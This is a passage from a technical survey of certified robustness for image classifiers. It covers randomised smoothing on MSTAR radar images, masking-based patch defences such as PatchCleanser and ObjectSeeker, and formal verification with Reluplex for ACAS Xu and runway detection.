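Smoothing has done much worse on radar images. In May 2026, Brignac and colleagues ran an MSTAR experiment with a classifier that labelled 90% of clean images correctly. Smoothing reduced this to 28.91% at a noise level of 0.01 and to 20% at 0.02. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. The lowest noise level in the original ImageNet table was 0.25.

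A lack of training on noisy images probably explains most of this collapse. An image with noise in every pixel is unlike anything in an ordinary training set, so a network trained only on clean images can't be expected to classify it correctly. Standard practice is therefore to train the network on noisy images or put a denoiser in front of it. In tests by Lin and colleagues, certified accuracy on photographs fell sharply without noise training. Brignac's team describes its classifier only as "pretrained" and reports no training with noise. The experiment shows that smoothing fails on a radar classifier that hasn't been prepared for noise, as researchers already expected, but not how well it would work on one that has.

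The paper reports, without explanation, that accuracy on clean images rose from 90% to 99.45% at a noise level of 0.002. This is odd because, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, that noise is about half a brightness step, and a vote among nearly identical copies should not correct nine errors in ten.

The experiment also did not test smoothing as a guarantee, because it measured accuracy under attack and reported no certified radii. Those radii would have been tiny anyway. With 100 copies per image and a noise level of 0.02, the certified radius cannot exceed 0.03 at the usual error probability, and using 100,000 copies would raise that limit only to 0.08. By comparison, the weakest attack in the study changed each pixel by up to 0.001, which gives an L2 size of up to 0.128 over 16,384 pixels. A fair test would require training the classifier with noise of at least 0.25 and reporting certified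 accuracy at several radii.

### Voting over synthesised views

Brignac and his co-authors used noise mainly as a comparison for semantic smoothing, their defence, which takes a vote across synthesised radar views. To synthesise a view, a neural network converts the received image and its viewing angles into a three-dimensional grid of features and renders the grid from a new angle. A diffusion model then turns the rendering into a radar image.

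With ten views, the defence scored 94.72% on clean images. Under PGD at 0.005 per pixel it scored 94.18%, while both the undefended classifier and the one smoothed with noise of 0.002 scored 0%. Against three SMGAA scatterers it scored 92.72%, and the undefended classifier scored 27.68%. With a single synthesised view, the defence still scored 82.36% under the same PGD attack, so most of the protection comes from resynthesising the image, and the vote adds a smaller improvement.

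Semantic smoothing scores far better than noise smoothing but provides no certificate. The proof for Gaussian noise works because an attack of size δ shifts the distribution of noisy copies by exactly δ. No similar rule is known for how an attack changes the view generator's output. A small change to the received image might alter all ten views in the same way, and the study did not include an adaptive attack that searched for such a change.

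The choice of dataset may also have helped. MSTAR's standard images include only one vehicle per class, so a generator trained on them may act as a second classifier, identifying the vehicle and reconstructing it largely from memorised training images.

The two methods could be combined. If the defender added Gaussian noise to the received image before generating views, the generator and classifier together would count as f, and the proof would apply to the combined system. Each certificate would then require thousands of synthesised images, and the generator would have to learn to work with noisy input.

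### Certificates for wrong answers

Cullen and colleagues stress in *Position* that even a valid certificate guarantees only that the classifier's answer will stay the same within the certified radius, even if that answer is wrong. If the image is already an adversarial example, the smallest perturbation that changes the answer may restore the correct class.

Smoothed classifiers often certify wrong answers even without an attacker. In the ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, full smoothing certified 70.1% of images, but only 56.1% of all images were both certified and correct, so about one certificate in five was for the wrong class. An attacker can also produce such cases deliberately. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes adversarial examples that use large-norm perturbations to obtain "spoofed" certificates.

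To give a correctly classified image a false certificate of radius r, an attacker must change the image by more than r. If the change were r or less, the original would lie inside the certified region around the received image, so both would get the same answer and the attack would fail. Zargarbashi's team describes the standard use of a certificate as accepting the prediction if the certified radius is at least as large as the attacker's budget, and abstaining otherwise.

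Cullen's team accepts that a classifier's answer cannot change if the attacker stays within the certified budget, but disputes whether anyone can know the attacker's budget. An intruder who edits stored images and wants to avoid notice may well stay within the certified one. Peng's group fooled one MSTAR network on every image using a PGD attack with an L2 size of no more than 0.40. A classifier with a certified radius of 1.16 would be immune to that attack and to every other attack of the same size, including future ones. Testing cannot establish this immunity, as the many broken defences show.

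The owner of a tank has no reason to stay within the same limit. The 5 by 5 reflector spot changes the image by more than twice the certified radius, so the altered image could receive a certificate of 1.16 for the wrong class. Smoothing therefore protects poorly against metal objects on the ground. It works best against attackers who need access to the radar computer, and good security on that computer already keeps them out.

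*Position* also argues that the word "guarantee" may lead users to drop other precautions, so that certificates become security theatre. Cullen and his co-authors support this with an analogy to privacy guarantees, but have not measured how users respond to certificates. The risk is plausible, and it is a reason to state the radius and the norm alongside every certificate, but not to abandon certificates.

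### Radii as a guide for attackers

An attacker can also use a published radius as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested an attack that uses this bound against certified models. It produced the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its median perturbation was more than 10% smaller. The paper recommends keeping both the radii and the vote shares secret.

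All the examples this attack finds lie outside the certified region, so it does not break any certificate. It lets the attacker make a smaller change, which people are less likely to notice. This advantage matters for edited images but hardly at all for a reflector or a coat of paint.

Keeping the certified radii secret would help only against some attackers. In the tests, the attacker had gradients and the noise level, and anyone with a full copy of the model can compute the radii themselves. Withholding the radii is still sensible for an online service and has no drawback for a military system. A manufacturer can show an authority the certified accuracy over a whole test set without releasing the radius for each input.

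### Rounding errors and fake certificates

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives a case in which smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example existed at a distance of 0.8.

When a computer adds noise to a pixel and rounds the sum, the result retains a trace of the original value, because some sums can arise from one starting value but not from another. Voráček and Hein built a single-pixel classifier that detects this trace. It returned class 1 for practically all noisy copies of the value 210/255, but for only 46% of noisy copies of 0. The smoothed classifier therefore returns the other class at 0, even though 0 is well inside the region certified around 210/255.

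The proof relies on overlap between the noisy copies of neighbouring images, and rounding can destroy that overlap. For many small colour images, there is another image, differing by at most 2/255 per value, whose noisy copies have almost no overlap with those of the first. Voráček and Hein estimate that a noisy copy of the first image has about a two in ten million chance of also being a possible copy of the second.

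Ordinary training does not reward a network for detecting such traces, and the classifiers the two researchers tested received almost the same certificates with exact methods. The danger is that a dishonest manufacturer could build a network that detects them. The researchers constructed a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, sorted into two classes, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They compare this to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected the emissions test and behaved differently during it.

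The corrected sampling procedure removes the problem for digital images with almost no extra computation. An authority that accepts smoothing certificates as evidence should therefore run this procedure itself and keep its test images secret, since the trick works only on images the manufacturer already has.

### Small changes to every pixel

Most benchmarks for robust accuracy limit the change to each pixel, usually to 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. Smoothing gives an L2 radius, which must be divided by √d to get an L-infinity radius for an image with d values, because changing every value by the same amount produces an L2 change √d times as large. The resulting guarantee is therefore much weaker for large images. *Position* includes the general form of this conversion as a warning that a certificate in one norm may offer little protection in another.

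A change of 8/255 to every value has an L2 size of 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image, 4.0 for a 128 by 128 radar image and 12.2 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph. The best certified accuracy at a radius of 3.0 in the ImageNet table was 29%. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, that radius corresponds to changing every value by about two brightness steps, or 2/255.

Other kinds of noise don't solve the problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved for a broad class of noise distributions that the largest certifiable L-infinity radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Gaussian noise already does about as well as this limit allows. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) derives a similar limit for any smoothing method that uses only the probability of the correct class. A method that used more information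 about the network could in principle do better.

Higher resolution can also allow a larger certified L2 radius. Cohen et al. point out that a large image stays recognisable under more noise than a small one, so the defender can add more noise. This helps when the extra pixels show the same object in more detail, but not when they only show more of the surrounding ground.

### Choosing the noise for each image

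In the ImageNet table, low noise gives high accuracy but cannot certify a large radius, while high noise can certify a large radius but for fewer images. Any single noise level is therefore a compromise, so dual smoothing uses one network to choose a noise level for each image and another to classify the image at that level.

Letting a network choose the noise level gives the attacker a new target, because a small change to the image might also change that choice. Sun and his co-authors proved that the certificate remains valid if the noise level is the same throughout the certified region. To guarantee that it is, they also smooth the network that chooses the noise level and certify its choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two error probabilities are summed. Certification takes about 60% longer than with a fixed noise level.

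Dual smoothing's reported gains over the best earlier adaptive method on ImageNet are 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. These are relative gains, equal to about three to seven percentage points. But in the same results, a fixed noise level of 0.5 did better than dual smoothing at all three radii, and a fixed level of 1.0 did better at a radius of 2.0. Dual smoothing compared better with fixed levels on CIFAR-10, where it beat the fixed level of 1.0 at every reported radius up to 2.5 and lost to the fixed level of 0.5 only at radii of 1.25 and below. An operator who knows which radius matters may still be better off with a fixed level.

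### Images combined with other data

Many systems combine an image with text or categorical data, and an attacker may change both. Certifying each input separately does not guarantee robustness when both change, even if both are images. Suppose the top class has 90% of the vote, and the attacker shifts each of two images by one standard deviation of the smoothing noise. Either change alone leaves the class with at least 61%. Together, the changes amount to a shift of √2 standard deviations, and the guaranteed share falls to 45%, which is no longer a majority.

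Text also has no simple distance measure, since words change in jumps. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to the Neyman-Pearson argument and ranked text-image combinations by a single ratio. The Gaussian noise on the image smooths out the jumps in the text, so one threshold on this ratio identifies the worst case. They tested the method on safety filters for text-image pairs that are harmless separately but harmful together, and on a table of mixed data.

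Their certificates also depart from the majority vote, in a way that would suit a detector whose main job is not to miss anything. The filter flags a pair as unsafe when the unsafe share of the vote exceeds a low threshold τ, so an attacker has to suppress nearly all the unsafe votes to hide it. If only the image changes, the radius becomes

R = σ · ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ) ).

In the earlier example, with a noise level of 0.5 and a share of 0.99, lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would increase the radius for an alarm from 1.16 to 1.80. The lower threshold would also produce more false alarms and weaken protection against an attacker who wants to cause them. To cover the 5 by 5 reflector spot, the detector would have to raise an alarm whenever about 0.4% of the noisy copies did, which few operators could tolerate.

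## Certified defences against patches

A printed patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount but leaves the rest of the image alone. Randomised smoothing is designed instead for an attacker who may alter every pixel, as long as the total change is small. In most tests the patch covers 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, which is a square of about 32 by 32 pixels. On a 75-centimetre-wide stop sign that fills the image, this would be a sticker about 11 centimetres across.

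If this patch changes each of its 3,072 colour values by half the brightness range, the L2 size of the change is 27.7, more than nine times the largest radius in the ImageNet smoothing results, 3.0. To stay within that radius, the patch could change each value by only about 14 of the 255 brightness steps, and few attackers would print a patch that faint.

A patch certificate assumes a limit on the size of the altered region but allows any content inside it. The attacker may place the patch anywhere and may know the model and the defence in full. Because the certificate covers every possible pixel value, it also covers the narrower range of colours a printer can produce.

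### Two rounds of masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021; presented at USENIX Security 2022) is the best-known certified defence against patches. It works with any image classifier. The defender covers part of the image with a blank square, called a mask, and classifies what remains. Since the defender doesn't know where the patch is, they try masks in many positions, chosen so that at least one must cover the whole patch.

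For a patch 32 pixels wide and six mask positions in each direction (36 masks in total), each mask must be 64 pixels wide, and neighbouring masks start 33 pixels apart. Along one edge of the image, the first mask covers pixels 0 to 63 and the second covers pixels 33 to 96. A patch that starts at pixel 32 or earlier ends by pixel 63, so the first mask hides it. The second mask hides a patch that starts at pixel 33. In general, a mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide, where p is the width of the patch and s is the step from one mask position to the next.

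In the first round, the network classifies 36 copies of the image, each with a different mask. If all the predictions agree, as they usually do on a clean image, the defence returns that prediction. If they differ, the defence tests each mask whose prediction is not the most common one. It keeps that mask in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second one. If the prediction never changes, the defence returns it; otherwise it discards that prediction and tests the next mask. If it discards them all, it returns the most common prediction from the first round.

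Suppose a patch makes the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Part of the patch is still visible in most of the 36 masked copies, and the network classifies these as "speed limit". One mask hides the whole patch, and the network classifies that copy as "stop". Adding a second mask to that copy cannot uncover the patch, so the classification should remain "stop" throughout the second round.

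### Why the patch cannot win

The proof starts from the clean image x with its correct label y. Suppose that the network f gives the right answer under every pair of masks:

f(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for all masks m₀ and m₁ in the set.

The symbol ⊙ means that the mask blanks out its part of the image. A pair may use the same mask twice, so the condition also covers single masks. Suppose an attacker adds a patch and mask M covers it. Applying M to the attacked image then gives the same result as applying it to the clean image. By the condition, the network's prediction is therefore correct under M, both alone and combined with any second mask.

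If all the first-round answers agree, they match the answer under M, which is correct. If the defence returns a less common answer after the second round, that answer stayed the same under every second mask, including M, and is correct because M hides the patch. Otherwise, every less common answer failed the second round, and the defence returns the most common one. That answer must be correct, because if it were wrong, the correct answer under M would have been among the less common ones and would have passed.

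Unlike smoothing, this proof uses no random noise and has no probability of error. However, it needs the true label, so a developer can count how many labelled test images pass but cannot certify that the answer to a new image is correct. Xiang and colleagues say they do not aim to guarantee individual images in the wild.

### The cost of 666 checks

An image counts as certified only if the network classifies it correctly under each of the 36 masks and each of the 630 pairs of different masks, 666 combinations in total. This takes far less computation than smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies. Running the defence takes even less, because 36 classifications are enough when they all agree.

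PatchCleanser took an average of 672 milliseconds per image on one graphics card of the time, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel about nine metres. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 44.3%, compared with about 62% for the slower version, because fewer masks have to be larger and so hide more of the object.

In its original evaluation, PatchCleanser correctly classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet images, compared with 84.8% for the same network without a defence. Its certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image was 62.1%, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier defence. Some of the later gains came from training networks on masked images, which *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) examines.

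Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report the highest recent figure, 75.5%, in *CertMask*. Their defence uses a single round of smaller masks, arranged so that six of them cover any possible patch. They describe it as much more efficient than PatchCleanser because the work grows in proportion to the number of masks rather than its square. But by their formula it needs 1,176 masks for a 2% patch, more than the 666 combinations PatchCleanser checks at worst, and they report no running times.

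The paper's theorems also do not fully support the 75.5% figure. When the answers differ, CertMask returns a class that appears exactly six times or, if there is none, the most common class. Suppose a patch fools the network on all but seven of the 1,176 copies, the six on which a mask hides the patch and one other. The correct class then appears seven times rather than six, and CertMask returns the wrong class. The four theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but they do not rule out this case.

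| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, patch of about 2% | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, 2021 | 83.9% | 62.1% | 36 to 666 runs, 672 ms on average |
| PatchCleanser with better training, as quoted by Lyu and colleagues | 82.4% | 64.9% | Not given |
| CertMask, 2025 | 84.5% | 75.5%, proof incomplete | 1,176 runs, no time reported |
| PatchCURE, in 2026 tests | 81.4% | 53.4% | Not given |
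| MRCert, 2026 | 81.3% | 39.5% | About 2.4 seconds to certify an image |

The last two rows come from *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which compares its own defence with *PatchCURE* (2023), a successor to PatchCleanser designed to need less computation. MRCert scores lower but offers a different kind of certificate, which can apply to an image that already contains a patch.

### Certifying an image that already has a patch

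Without the true label, an operator could still check whether the network gives the same answer under every pair of masks as it does for the unmasked image. A clean image can pass this check, but if a patch has fooled the network, hiding the patch changes the answer and the check fails. PatchCleanser may return the right class for an attacked image, but the operator cannot certify that answer.

MRCert uses up to four masks at a time to distinguish clean images from those with one patch, and applies a separate test to each group. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with 32-pixel patches. Of the images that the patch caused the undefended network to misclassify, MRCert certified and correctly classified 24.8%, and PatchCURE none. The certificate depends on the image containing at most one patch, no larger than the stated size, and the operator cannot verify this.

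Guaranteeing an alarm is easier than guaranteeing the right answer, and *CrossCert* (2024) builds on this distinction. Minority Reports, an older masking defence that guarantees an alarm, reached 74.3% in the PatchCleanser paper's tests. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) also tested such defences against actual patch attacks, and its own method succeeded more than 80% of the time on every dataset and patch size. An alarm is useful to an analyst who can look at the image again, but it is much less useful to a driverless car, and an attacker who wants to stop the car may trigger one deliberately.

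### Masks that hide the speed limit

Masking works better on ImageNet than on speed limit signs, because a dog is still recognisable with part of its body covered, while a speed limit sign depends on two or three digits. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to 2,000 images of German road signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of each image. With ordinary training, it certified only 1.7% of images for a small network and 4.8% for a larger one. The small network misread more than half of the signs when a mask covered the centre, and none of the 651 speed limit images was certified.

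The researchers then trained the networks on signs covered by pairs of the defence's masks, mostly placed near the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%. The proof still applies because only the network changed.

The larger network also did better against actual patches, with 85.7% accuracy compared with 76.6% for an ordinary network without a defence. These patches were digital, and Saxena's team had not optimised them against the defence. But accuracy on clean signs fell from 99.2% to 93.7%, which made errors on them about eight times as common. A carmaker would have to weigh those extra errors against protection from an attack that most drivers will never encounter.

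### When the attacker wants an object to vanish

A classifier outputs one label per image, so the defence can compare labels across masked copies. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to images with several labels. Detection is harder because a detector must find an unknown number of objects and draw a box around each. A mask may hide one pedestrian and leave another visible, so disagreement between masked copies is normal even without an attack. If the patch makes a pedestrian vanish, the error is a missing box rather than a wrong label that the defence could correct.

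*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) therefore keeps bounding boxes instead of counting votes. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image, then runs the detector on each side of every line with the other side blanked out. This takes 120 runs, plus one on the full image. If a line doesn't cross the patch, one of its sides is patch-free, and the detector can find the pedestrian there if enough of them is on that side.

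This produces many duplicates, so ObjectSeeker drops a box from a half-image if a box of the same class from the full image covers more than 60% of it. An attacker may try to exploit this rule by creating a box that displaces the good one, but the proof limits the damage. If a box from a clean half covers half of the object and nothing else, any box that displaces it must still cover at least 60% of that half, or 30% of the object.

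By default, ObjectSeeker's certificate guarantees only that some box of the right class overlaps the object, however slightly. That may be enough for a car to brake, but not for it to steer around a cyclist. The certificate also doesn't cover false objects. ObjectSeeker can accept a box found on a single masked copy of the image, which may even make it easier for an attacker to create a phantom pedestrian.

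The table gives the share of objects certified against a patch covering 1% of the image. VOC and COCO are collections of everyday photographs. The detectors were set to find 80% of the objects in VOC and 60% of those in COCO without an attack, so they could certify at most those shares.

| Detector and images | Patch far from the object | Patch close to it | Patch over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOR, VOC | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
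| Swin, VOC | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| YOLOR, COCO | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| Swin, COCO | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |

"Far" means a gap of more than 10% of the image's height and width, and "over" means the patch touches the object's box. The last column also gives the result for an attacker who can put the patch anywhere, because that attacker will put it over the object. The high figures apply to a poster beside the road, while the low figures apply to a sticker on a vehicle or a pattern on a shirt. Some failures are unavoidable because the patch can cover a small object completely.

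Xiang's team reduced the running time on VOC to 40 milliseconds per image, fast enough for video at 25 frames per second. Their optimisations included using eight graphics cards, more hardware than most cars carry for one camera.

Certified successors to ObjectSeeker are hard to find. Most recent defences for detectors are supported by testing rather than certification, including *DisPatch* (2025), which uses a diffusion model to replace patches with harmless content. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that the defence PAD remained robust under adaptive attacks, while another, SAC, was easy to bypass.

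### More patches and larger ones

The stop-sign attack by Eykholt's team used several stickers, which breaks the usual assumption of a single patch. PatchCleanser can handle two patches by treating every pair of masks as one mask, but the developer must then check combinations of up to four masks. With the same 36 masks, this raises the number of combinations from 666 to 66,711. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches each covering 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% against one patch covering 2%. For two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or larger, Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor CrossCert's defence certified any images.

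The share of objects that ObjectSeeker certified against patches placed over them fell to 5.1% with two patches of 0.5% each. This figure is an estimate, because the evaluation covered only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of patch positions.

A patch can also be larger than the defender assumed. In the example with 64-pixel masks, the first and second masks each leave one column of pixels uncovered if the patch is 33 pixels wide and starts at pixel 32. One column probably won't fool the network, but the proof no longer applies. If the patch is much larger, all 36 copies may agree on the wrong class, and the defence returns that class without a second round.

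The defender can allow for larger patches by assuming a larger size from the start, but certified accuracy on ImageNet then falls to 46.1% for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and to 20.5% for one of 112 by 112, a quarter of the image. Accuracy on clean images stays above 80%. Allowing for different shapes also reduces certified accuracy, which fell from 68.2% to 49.8% when the defence had to protect against every rectangle covering 1% of the image, including long thin strips. ObjectSeeker runs without assuming a patch size or shape, but the developer must still choose a size to calculate how many objects it certifies.

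For a camera on a moving car, it is hard to choose the patch size that a certificate should assume. When the car halves its distance to a sticker on a road sign, the sticker's share of the full image roughly quadruples. If the software first crops the image to the sign, the share stays about the same, but the guarantee then depends on a detector having found the sign. The patch can also affect pixels outside its own area, because compression alters neighbouring pixels and a very bright patch can change the exposure of the whole image. The published certificates start from the stored image and ignore both effects.

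None of these certificates covers paint over a whole vehicle, like the stripes on Russian trucks, because a mask that hides all the paint also hides the truck. The model would then have to identify the truck from the road alone.

### Small objects and radar images

No certified patch defence for aerial or radar images appears to have been published, and existing certified defences would probably struggle with aerial images. In the satellite images from RAND's study, each pixel covers 30 centimetres, so a car is about 15 pixels long and 6 wide. In a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image at that resolution, a patch covering 1% of the image would be 30 metres across and would hide the car completely, so it makes little sense to define the assumed patch size as a share of the image.

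If the patch instead covers only part of the roof, like those that lowered a detector's confidence in the tests by Du's team, ObjectSeeker can protect the car only if one of its lines separates the patch from enough of the rest of the vehicle. With 30 lines in each direction, they are 33 pixels apart, and many cars would fit between them. Drawing a line at every pixel would take about 4,000 detector runs per image, and the detector would still have to recognise a car from a strip a few pixels wide.

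Radar looks more promising in some respects, because a patch certificate would cover a reflector that brightened a spot of 5 by 5 pixels, however bright the spot. Smoothing could not certify a classifier against such a reflector. Four reflectors facing outwards might count as a single patch from many directions, since each is bright only from its own side. However, if the developer used 36 masks on a 128 by 128 image, each would have to be 25 pixels wide, enough to hide much of a tank. The network would therefore need training on masked images, as it did with road signs. Real echoes also spread beyond the bright spot, and waves that bounce between the reflector and the hull can appear elsewhere in the image, outside the mask.

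The standard MSTAR images would be a poor test of such a defence, because a network that relies on the ground around the vehicle might still give the right answer when the masks hide the vehicle. It might therefore achieve very high certified accuracy without having learned to recognise the vehicle.

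## Aviation: formal verification and regulatory approval

The image certificates described so far guarantee only that a model's answer will not change. For ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, researchers proved the stronger guarantee that its neural networks never give certain kinds of wrong advice within stated ranges of inputs. They used formal verification, which uses mathematics instead of testing to establish that a system meets a written requirement.

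### Proofs about collision avoidance

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft to keep its course or turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its designers first stored the advice in a 2-gigabyte table, then trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network to use. The network scores five options ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

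Earlier approval work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that such tests cannot rule out errors at inputs nobody tried. Their program, Reluplex, searches a continuous range of inputs for a counterexample. To check that a network never answers "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, the user asks for an input in that region that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score, which would make it the network's answer. If Reluplex establishes that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

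The search is hard because each network has 300 hidden units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies the ReLU function, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If the case for each unit were fixed, the whole network would be linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, could solve the problem. But 300 units with two cases each allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

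Reluplex avoids most of these combinations. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables, allows them to break the ReLU rule temporarily, and corrects the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases only after correcting the same unit five times. Often it needed to split on only about a tenth of the units. The table shows the results for ten properties.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
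|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
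| Consistent advice in a particular region (four properties) | 1 for each | Proved for all | 89 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row was a real error, in which the network disagreed with the table it was supposed to imitate. Simulations had already suggested this, and the team planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples in the second row were harmless and came from a mistake in the requirement. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, and reviewers found this acceptable.

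Reluplex can also prove that small changes to one input leave the advice the same. At one of the five inputs tested, the proof took six seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1. Reluplex could prove a similar property for all inputs at once only on small networks.

The proofs cover only the network's advice. Proving that an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid a collision also requires analysing how the two aircraft move. Reluplex also calculates with rounded numbers, which can invalidate a proof, as they did for randomised smoothing. Katz and colleagues leave stricter guarantees to future work. The proofs also don't protect against an attacker who falsifies the intruder's position, because the network still receives a valid input and may give the advice its designers intended, but for an aircraft that isn't there.

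### Why "runway" has no formula

ACAS Xu's properties are easy to write down because every input is a physical quantity. "Directly ahead" is a narrow range of angles, and "distant" is a minimum distance. The original table also supplies the correct outputs for comparison. However, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that researchers have formally verified only selected properties, not the networks' agreement with the whole table.

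A network that detects runways in camera images should satisfy the requirement "if the image contains a runway, report it". This requirement cannot be written as a set of limits on pixel values, because a bright pixel may be runway paint in one image and cloud in another. A formula that picked out exactly the images with runways would be a perfect runway detector, and the developer would not need the network.

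Developers cannot check every possible image, because even a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible versions. They therefore verify a narrower property. They take an image whose correct label they know, define changes that should not affect the label, and try to prove that the network's answer stays the same for all of them. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, the type commonly used for images, but someone still has to choose the images and the changes.

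### Interval bound propagation

Exact searches like Reluplex can take exponentially longer as networks grow, so many verifiers calculate bounds on the output instead. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of each input and calculates bounds on the value of every unit, layer by layer. If the output bounds exclude a wrong answer, no input in those ranges can produce one.

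Consider a network with two inputs and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

where x₁ lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [−0.1, 0.1]. The value of x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and at most 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. The limits for x₁ + x₂ are the same. Both values are always positive, so the ReLU functions leave them unchanged. The method then combines the extremes:

0.8 − 1.2 ≤ y ≤ 1.2 − 0.8, so y lies in [−0.4, 0.4].

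The output can never reach these limits. Since both units are positive, y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₂, which lies in [−0.2, 0.2]. The lower limit of −0.4 would require x₁ to be 0.9 in the first unit and 1.1 in the second. Interval bound propagation allows this because it ignores that both units share the same inputs.

If safety requires y to stay below 0.3, this network is safe, but the method cannot certify it. Limits that are too wide can prevent a safe network from being certified, but they never cause an unsafe network to be certified.

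One remedy is to split the inputs. If the verifier divides the range of x₁ into four equal parts and treats each separately, the limits shrink to [−0.25, 0.25], and the network passes. However, halving the range of every pixel in a 32 by 32 image would produce 2¹⁰²⁴ cases. Another remedy is to carry a formula for each unit through the network instead of two numbers. This gives the exact answer −2x₂ here, but only an approximation when a unit can be either positive or negative.

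The strongest current verifiers use an approach called branch and bound, which calculates approximate limits and splits the problem only where those limits are too wide. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) names α-β-CROWN as the leading example, based on recent verification competitions.

### A runway classifier and a moving camera

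Durand and colleagues, from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, tried to verify a classifier that detects whether a runway is visible. Its output would help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach or perform a go-around (climb away and try again).

Researchers have considered small camera movements instead of a fixed perturbation budget for each pixel. When a camera turns slightly, pixels at the edge of a white line can change from black to white. A per-pixel budget large enough to allow this change also allows vast numbers of noisy images that no moving camera could record, and a network may fail on those.

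If the scene is flat, geometry determines which part of the original image each pixel shows after the camera moves. A pixel's brightness therefore follows a curve as the camera turns. The method draws straight lines above and below this curve and uses a limit on the curve's steepness to prove that the curve never crosses them. A verifier called VENUS then checks whether the network gives the same answer for every image whose pixel values lie between these lines.

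The researchers used a small network and reduced the images to 32 by 32 pixels to make verification feasible. The classifier labelled 594 of 656 test images correctly but missed 26 of 187 runways, even though they had left out images in which the runway covered between 1 and 25 pixels. They then selected some of the correctly classified images for verification, and the method certified 16% of these for camera movements of 10 centimetres and only 1% for rotations of 1°.

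They report no running times for the runway classifier, but they do for standard benchmark networks, which they verified on a laptop. The table shows the share of images certified for sideways camera turns of up to 5°. The times are per image, averaged over six kinds of camera movement.

| Task | Image size | Share certified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 28 by 28 | 25% | 50 seconds |
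| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 32 by 32 | 7% | 32 minutes |
| German road signs | 30 by 30 | 0% | 94 minutes |

For the road signs, the verifier ran out of time on 178 of 600 checks, so some of those images may be safe. Some of the runway images that were not certified may also be safe. When an aircraft is a kilometre from the runway, moving the camera sideways by 10 centimetres changes the direction of the runway by about 0.006°, a tiny fraction of a pixel in such a small image. This seems unlikely to change most of the classifier's answers. Loose bounds, or the way the study models the camera, may explain many of the missing certificates. Durand and colleagues describe the results as practical vulnerabilities, but a low certification rate is not enough to support that claim.

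Training may also be part of the problem. The team trained the classifier on images randomly rotated by up to 10°, yet they could certify almost no images for a 1° rotation. Learning from random examples does not make a network easy to verify, and the researchers suggest training it specifically for robustness.

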